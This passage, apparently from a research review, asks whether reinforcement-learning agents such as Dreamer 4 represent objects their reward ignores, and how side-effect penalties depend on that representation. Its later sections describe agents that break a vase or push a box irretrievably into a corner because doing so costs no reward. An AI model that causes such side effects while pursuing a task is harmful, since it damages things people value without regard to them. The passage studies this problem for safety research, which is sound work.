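*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act randomly or can't see the whole state. In this version, after a well-chosen first action, the agent can achieve the goals used in the proof by moving at random, without observing whether it has succeeded. Its policy then contains information about how the vase behaves, but its latent state does not have to represent whether the vase is currently standing. Cifuentes also notes that if the goals concern observations instead of true states, an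 optimal agent may not need to know the underlying world.

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) narrow the result to the parts of the environment that an agent has mastered. They prove that any agent with a fixed, imperfect policy based on the current state will do arbitrarily badly, relative to the best possible, on some sufficiently long goal, so no such agent can meet a single performance guarantee for goals of every length. They instead derive a guarantee for individual transitions, based on goals that test each one. An agent whose successes never depended on a vase may accurately predict how a door opens and still have a completely wrong model of how the vase falls.

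In practice, a few goals can be enough to produce a fairly complete model of the things those goals depend on. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) trained an agent to move the tip of the Reacher arm to four positions. It then extracted a model of the arm's movement from the agent and used that model to train a nearly optimal policy for three new goals. More capable agents tended to contain more accurate models. However, the arm's joints determine where its tip is, so they are causal ancestors of the original rewards, and bisimulation would keep them too. The result therefore doesn't show that the agent would have modelled an unrewarded object.

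### World models pretrained without reward

Broad pretraining can preserve unrewarded objects even if no goal involves them. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presents Dreamer 4, which learned from 2,541 hours of people playing the video game Minecraft. One network first learns to compress and reconstruct the video, with up to 90% of each image hidden. A second network then learns to predict the compressed frames from earlier frames and the player's actions. Neither network uses reward at this stage.

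The researchers introduce reward when they adapt the model to a set of tasks, while still training it to predict video. The part of the network that receives the current task can use information from the rest of the network, but not the reverse, so the task can't directly change what the model predicts. In the final stage, the agent practises inside the model, and training changes only the small networks that output its actions and values.

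A human player tried to complete 16 tasks inside the model, without the real game, and succeeded at 14, compared with 5 for the best earlier model tested. The tasks included placing and breaking blocks, riding a boat and fighting monsters. Dreamer 4 can thus predict what actions do to many kinds of object, and it learned this mainly by predicting video. A robot pretrained in this way on household videos would probably represent vases, even if it never earned a reward involving one.

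This reliance on learning without reward began before Dreamer 4. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), which introduced DreamerV3, the researchers blocked either the reward and value signals or the reconstruction signal from training the latent state, and found that performance depended mostly on reconstruction. CausalDreamer uses a pretrained model of the Dreamer 4 type. Jha and colleagues added four groups and trained them to jointly reproduce the original encoding, so irrelevant content moved to other groups instead of disappearing.

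Dreamer 4 can still lose track of objects for other reasons. It uses only the last 9.6 seconds of video, so it could fail to reproduce a vase that has been out of view for longer. Items in the player's inventory also sometimes change without cause.

The world model may also represent something that the policy never receives. In Dreamer 4, one part of the network receives the task and learns to predict actions and rewards, and the policy acts on that part's output. That output could leave out a vase that the rest of the model represents. A probe could then detect the vase in the world model but not in the policy's input.

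### Failing to represent a vase and failing to protect it

If a vase is missing from everything the policy receives, the robot can't change its behaviour to protect the vase. It may still leave the vase intact by chance, for instance because the designer limited its speed or because its usual route runs along the other wall.

An agent that represents the vase may still not protect it. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) includes a test in which a box blocks the agent's way to its goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where the agent can't retrieve it. The agent needs information about the box to get past it, but its reward doesn't depend on whether the box ends up in the corner.

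*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) reviews side effects that occur when an agent acts on a model that ignores some aspects of its environment. An agent trained on one narrow reward, with a representation close to bisimulation, could break a vase beside its path because its representation leaves the vase out. A broadly trained agent could represent the same vase accurately and still break it, because doing so doesn't reduce its reward. The two agents might behave identically, so a designer couldn't tell from watching them which problem to fix.

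The difference matters for attempts to penalise side effects. Amodei and colleagues discuss a penalty based on the distance between the present state and the initial one. They call this very naive, because the agent would also resist changes made by other people or by nature. A better version compares the present state with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. They warn that both versions may be very sensitive to the state representation. If the representation is an exact bisimulation for the delivery task, the distance between an intact and a broken vase beside the path is 0, so breaking the vase adds nothing to the penalty.

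A penalty from outside the agent avoids this problem. If a separate camera watches the vase and the designer subtracts reward whenever the vase breaks, the vase becomes a causal ancestor of the reward, and the encoder has to represent it to predict the penalty. The encoder may not need many examples to learn this. In Pendharkar's experiments with a rewarded bit that the agent couldn't control, the encoder normally lost the bit if it trained without reward. Providing the reward for 2% of the training steps raised the probe's accuracy to 77%. A real vase is much harder to recognise than a patch in the corner of a tiny image, so it would probably need more examples.

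If the agent already represents the vase, the designer needs to change the reward but may not need to retrain the encoder. One could test whether it does by freezing the encoder and training a new policy with a reward for keeping the vase intact. If the new policy learns to protect the vase, the encoder must have kept enough information about it, and the old policy didn't use it. If the new policy fails, the encoder may have discarded that information, though the new task could also be hard to learn.
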